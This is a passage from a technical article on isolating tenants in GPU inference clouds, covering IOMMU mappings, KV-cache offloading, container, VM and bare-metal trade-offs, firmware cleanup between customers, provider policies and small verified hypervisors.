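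API customers' security also depends on where their provider runs its inference engine. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, describe a well-known inference provider that rented space on a badly isolated Kubernetes cluster. They demonstrated an attack between two tenants of their own and concluded that any tenant could have read the provider's traffic. An attacker might also have changed the model's answers, which is dangerous when a customer's coding agent runs commands it receives from the model. The causes were old software and open network settings, which even a perfect IOMMU configuration would not have fixed.

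### Moving cached attention data to host memory

When GPU memory fills up, the engine can move cached attention data to host memory, which sends a lot of traffic through the IOMMU. For each token, the engine stores one key and one value per head in every layer. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per value needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or 320 KiB per token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens takes about 3.3 GB. Ozeri and Harnik measured about 50 GB/s in one direction on an H100, and at that speed the copy takes about 66 milliseconds.

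vLLM copies the data into a pool of pinned host memory, according to vLLM's *KV Offloading Usage Guide*. A sample configuration from Ozeri and colleagues sets aside 107 GB, enough for about 328,000 tokens of this model, or 33 such conversations. The page size makes a large difference to both the copy and the pool:

| | 4 KB pages | 2 MB pages |
|---|---|---|
| Pages for 10,000 tokens | 800,000 | about 1,563 |
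| Time between new pages at 50 GB/s | 0.08 µs | 42 µs |
| Added delay if each lookup takes 400 ns and none overlap | 320 ms | 0.6 ms |
| IOMMU entries for the 107 GB pool | 26 million | 51,200 |
| Memory for those entries, at 8 bytes each | 210 MB | 0.4 MB |

The 320 milliseconds is a worst case, because real hardware overlaps lookups. But any delay that remains adds to the customer's wait when the data comes back. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) describes a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document. With a 405-billion-parameter model, moving the document's 33 GB of saved data to the GPU takes about 500 milliseconds, while computing the new tokens takes only 12.8 milliseconds. The GPU is already waiting for the link, so slow translation would lengthen the wait.

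Larger copies don't solve this unless the operator also provides 2 MB pages. vLLM groups tokens into blocks of 16. When Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which has the dimensions in the example, is divided among four GPUs, older versions of vLLM split each block into 8 KB pieces, while version 0.12 uses 1.25 MB pieces. Moving 10,000 tokens now takes 2,500 copies instead of 400,000, and Ozeri and Harnik report that the new layout made offloading about ten times faster. But if the host still maps its memory in 4 KB pages, each 1.25 MB piece covers 320 of them.

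The pool also stays mapped while the engine runs. NVIDIA describes its size as the total pinned memory that the engine's workers share. The GPU can therefore reach every conversation in the pool until the engine overwrites it, even after the customer has left.

The network card may need the same access, as in one of the arrangements Ozeri and colleagues describe, where another server fetches saved data from the pool by RDMA. With that access, a compromised card could read the conversations without involving the GPU.

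When a virtual machine has a whole GPU, the host has usually pinned and mapped the guest's memory already, so an engine's pool adds no mappings. On a container host, each engine's pool adds 107 GB of mapped memory to the IOMMU domain that all the GPU's customers share.

Operators have a strong reason to accept this exposure. In Ozeri and colleagues' benchmark on two H100s, GPU memory filled at about 64 conversations, and throughput then fell sharply without offloading. Offloading to host memory maintained throughput until about 128 conversations. Beyond that, adding local storage more than doubled throughput compared with the alternatives.

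### Customers' own code on a shared GPU

The table's container row, which says containers are unsuitable for customers who don't trust one another, is the most open to dispute. Most of the published attacks no longer work if the operator updates the container software, turns on ECC, partitions the GPU with MIG and restricts the IOMMU's mappings. A customer who needs a seventh of a GPU would also rather not pay for a whole one.

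Operators don't reliably keep up with the updates. Nanos and colleagues tested 25 GPU clouds between April and July 2026. At several of them, a container could still gain root access to its host through an NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw that NVIDIA had fixed a year earlier. The host in these tests was a virtual machine, which the researchers didn't try to escape. On a container host with no virtual machine, the same access would have given the researchers other customers' data.

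Even if the operator installs updates promptly, all the customers still depend on one kernel and one GPU driver. GPUBreach took over the host through that driver with the IOMMU on, and the next flaw of this kind will affect every customer until the operator fixes it. Customers can't schedule the fix themselves. Because they share a kernel, they also have to use the same driver version, even when, in Red Hat's example, one needs version 560 for a new feature and another needs version 550 for compatibility.

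Customers can share a GPU without sharing a kernel. With vGPU and MIG on a recent card, each customer can have a separate virtual machine and IOMMU domain while paying for only part of the GPU. Timing leaks and attacks on the GPU's memory chips remain possible.

NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* gives similar advice for clouds. It assigns each worker virtual machine to exactly one tenant and warns that containers inside it may be less isolated from each other than virtual machines are. Containers are still a good choice for teams within one company, or for any customers who would accept seeing each other's data. They share the GPU with little overhead, and the IOMMU still limits accidental damage to the host.

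### Virtual machines with whole GPUs

The IOMMU provides most of the isolation between customers only when each customer has their own GPU, because it can then confine each GPU to its customer's memory. The remaining risks are in the hypervisor and in traffic the IOMMU doesn't check.

Nanos and colleagues consider virtual machines on shared hardware less risky than containers, but not sufficient as the only barrier. They report breaking out of both virtual machines and containers, but don't give enough detail to tell whether DMA played any part. NVIDIA recommends reserving each server for one tenant where possible.

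When a server is divided among customers, the scheduling software must account for how the GPUs assigned to each virtual machine are connected. Suppose a server's eight GPUs form two NVLink groups of four. If the software tracks only the number of free GPUs, it might give a customer one from each group. Red Hat warns that those two GPUs would communicate slowly, and that scheduling mistakes can also break the isolation the groups were meant to provide.

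VMware describes a service virtual machine, with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, that runs NVIDIA's Fabric Manager and divides the server's GPUs into partitions. It has to start before any virtual machine that uses a GPU. VMware presents the arrangement as a demonstration and doesn't yet support sharing the NVSwitch chips this way in production.

Renting out the entire server as one virtual machine avoids this work. It also makes pinning much less wasteful, because no other customer needs the pinned memory. NVIDIA's sample configuration for a server with eight H200 GPUs gives one virtual machine about 89% of the server's memory. The main drawback is unused GPU capacity. A customer who needs three GPUs but has to rent eight leaves five idle, and GPUs are the server's most expensive hardware.

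### Bare metal and what a customer leaves behind

On a bare-metal server, the customer has root access and can configure the IOMMU however they like, or turn it off. This doesn't endanger other customers' host memory, because nobody else is using the server, but there is a danger when the operator rents the server to someone else.

Large customers often accept that danger. In Computer Weekly's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), Oracle executive Nathan Thomas says the company's largest customers choose bare metal to avoid a "tax" on efficiency and security. Oracle has an interest in saying so, but NVIDIA also considers bare metal the best isolation at the single-server level. NVIDIA adds that it costs the most, partly because of the work of cleaning a server between customers.

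Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove everything a customer may have changed on a server. Eclypsium demonstrated this in 2019 with Cloudborne, an attack on the baseboard management controller, which is a small separate computer that lets operators control a server remotely. A customer could alter the controller's firmware, and the change remained for the next customer if the provider didn't reinstall that firmware.

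Modern network cards create a similar security risk. NVIDIA's BlueField cards contain an Arm processor with its own memory and Linux system, and cloud providers use them to enforce network separation between tenants. According to Nanos and colleagues, the default mode lets anyone with root on the server access that processor and install software on it. They found this access available on at least one provider's server. Reinstalling the server does not change the software on the card.

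A tampered card can also use DMA to attack the next customer, whose only protection is then their own IOMMU settings. Those settings may be weak, especially if the customer has followed NVIDIA's or AMD's performance advice for bare metal. That advice is therefore safe only if the card is free of tampering when the customer receives it.

### Handing over a GPU

A GPU that moves from one customer's virtual machine to another's should go through five steps:

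1. Stop DMA. The host ends the virtual machine and turns off the GPU's bus-master setting, which allows a device to send memory requests. It keeps the old customer's memory pinned until the GPU has stopped, so that a late write can't land in reused memory.
2. Reset the GPU. This ends its programs and clears its working state. VMware's guide selects a function-level reset, which restarts one function without restarting its neighbours on the bus. Firmware stored on the card survives.
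3. Clear the memory. This includes the GPU's main memory, its scratch memory and registers, and the host memory that the old virtual machine used.
4. Check the firmware against known-good versions, or reinstall it.
5. Change the domain. The host removes any remaining mappings, clears the IOTLB and any translations cached in the GPU, waits for confirmation, and attaches the GPU to the new customer's domain.

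The GPU often changes domains twice. Clearing its memory usually requires a driver on the host, so the GPU has to leave the old customer's domain before step 3. The host should put it in a domain that maps only the driver's buffers, not in identity mode, because the GPU's firmware can't be trusted yet.

Altered firmware could also report the memory as cleared when it isn't, or report a false version number. If the check in step 4 fails, the operator has to repair the firmware and repeat the earlier steps. The check is more convincing when separate hardware does it, or when the GPU supports attestation.

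NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes an automated cleanup process for bare-metal servers. The management software restarts the server into a cleaning system and moves its network cards back to the operator's network. It then checks the boot measurements if the operator has enabled attestation, erases the drives, checks a memory-clearing setting, cleans up the InfiniBand network configuration and verifies the server's inventory. A server whose solid-state drives fail to erase can't return to the pool.

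The process is weaker for GPUs than for drives. The memory check confirms that a firmware variable is set to 1, which requests that the firmware clear main memory at the next restart. The cleanup report has no separate result for GPU memory. A restart or power cycle may well clear that memory, but the checklist doesn't require evidence that it did. Operators reinstall the firmware and drain all power from the server only if their policy requires it.

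NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* requires clouds to wipe all volatile memory between tenants, explicitly including GPU memory, and to reset the BIOS and the security chip that stores boot measurements. According to the introduction to NVIDIA (2026)'s cloud requirements, these apply mainly to companies that supply GPU capacity to NVIDIA itself, so customers of other clouds can't assume they are covered.

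### What cloud providers publish

Oracle publishes the most definite policy on firmware. According to Oracle's *Secure Compute*, a dedicated hardware component power-cycles each server, has known firmware installed and confirms the result. Oracle does this for every new server and between tenancies, whatever the customer rents. An Oracle blog post says the process covers all the server's firmware, which would include the GPU's if Oracle means "all" literally.

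AWS tries to prevent firmware changes. *The components of the Nitro System* describes a security chip that stops the main processors from updating firmware on a bare-metal server. At each start, a separate controller verifies the system firmware before letting those processors run. For virtual machines, a minimal hypervisor assigns the GPUs. It has no network software, shell or peripheral drivers, which would leave an attacker little to exploit.

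CoreWeave uses bare-metal servers without a hypervisor, separates customers' networks with BlueField-3 cards, and states that every server has only one tenant. Lambda runs the same family of cards in a mode that prevents the customer's operating system from accessing them, which closes the path that Nanos and colleagues found open elsewhere. Lambda also gives bare-metal customers access to the security chip so they can check the boot measurements themselves.

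Providers that rent out whole GPU servers can still run virtual machines on them. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* reports that Nebius and Crusoe do this because virtual machines start faster and simplify storage and network isolation.

These are the providers' own accounts, and the Oracle and AWS documents describe firmware in much more detail than GPU memory. Independent tests of the wider market are less reassuring, as Nanos and colleagues found clouds that passed machines from one tenant to the next without setting them up afresh. They withheld most of the providers' names and didn't publish failure rates, so their findings show that such gaps exist but not how common they are. A customer could reasonably ask a provider for the cleaning record of a specific server, including its GPUs and network cards.

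### Smaller hypervisors

In the virtual-machine case, isolation depends on the software that writes the IOMMU's tables. Making that software smaller can make it more trustworthy. NOVA, an open-source microhypervisor, stays small by leaving device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs outside it. The company BlueRock added DMA remapping for AMD machines to NOVA in June 2026 and turned it on by default. According to Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure*, NOVA controls access for each device and each page, and it can log the requests that the IOMMU blocks.

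A program needs explicit permission from NOVA to assign a device to a *DMA space*, NOVA's equivalent of a domain. On Arm machines, the table entry that links a device to its page tables is 512 bits long, too long to change in one operation. Steinberg (2026) explains in *Making the NOVA Microhypervisor fit for thousands of Devices and Interrupts* that NOVA avoids exposing a half-written entry by filling it in while the "valid" bit is off, clearing cached copies and then turning the bit on. To detach a device, NOVA turns the bit off, then clears the cached translations before reusing the entry.

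Steinberg reports that NOVA runs on an x86 cloud server with 10 IOMMUs and 451 PCI Express devices, so the design can handle large machines. But the project page, *NOVA Microhypervisor*, describes the code as "experimental and not feature complete". Steinberg's correctness proofs have focused on code shared by all processor types. As of early 2026, he listed memory spaces and their interaction with hardware translation caches as the next parts to verify. Mistakes in those parts could give a GPU access to the wrong pages.

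AWS is pursuing the same goal commercially with its Nitro Isolation Engine. AWS (2026) says it has mathematically verified that the engine is free of memory errors and crashes and behaves as specified. That is a stronger basis for a production cloud than NOVA offers today.
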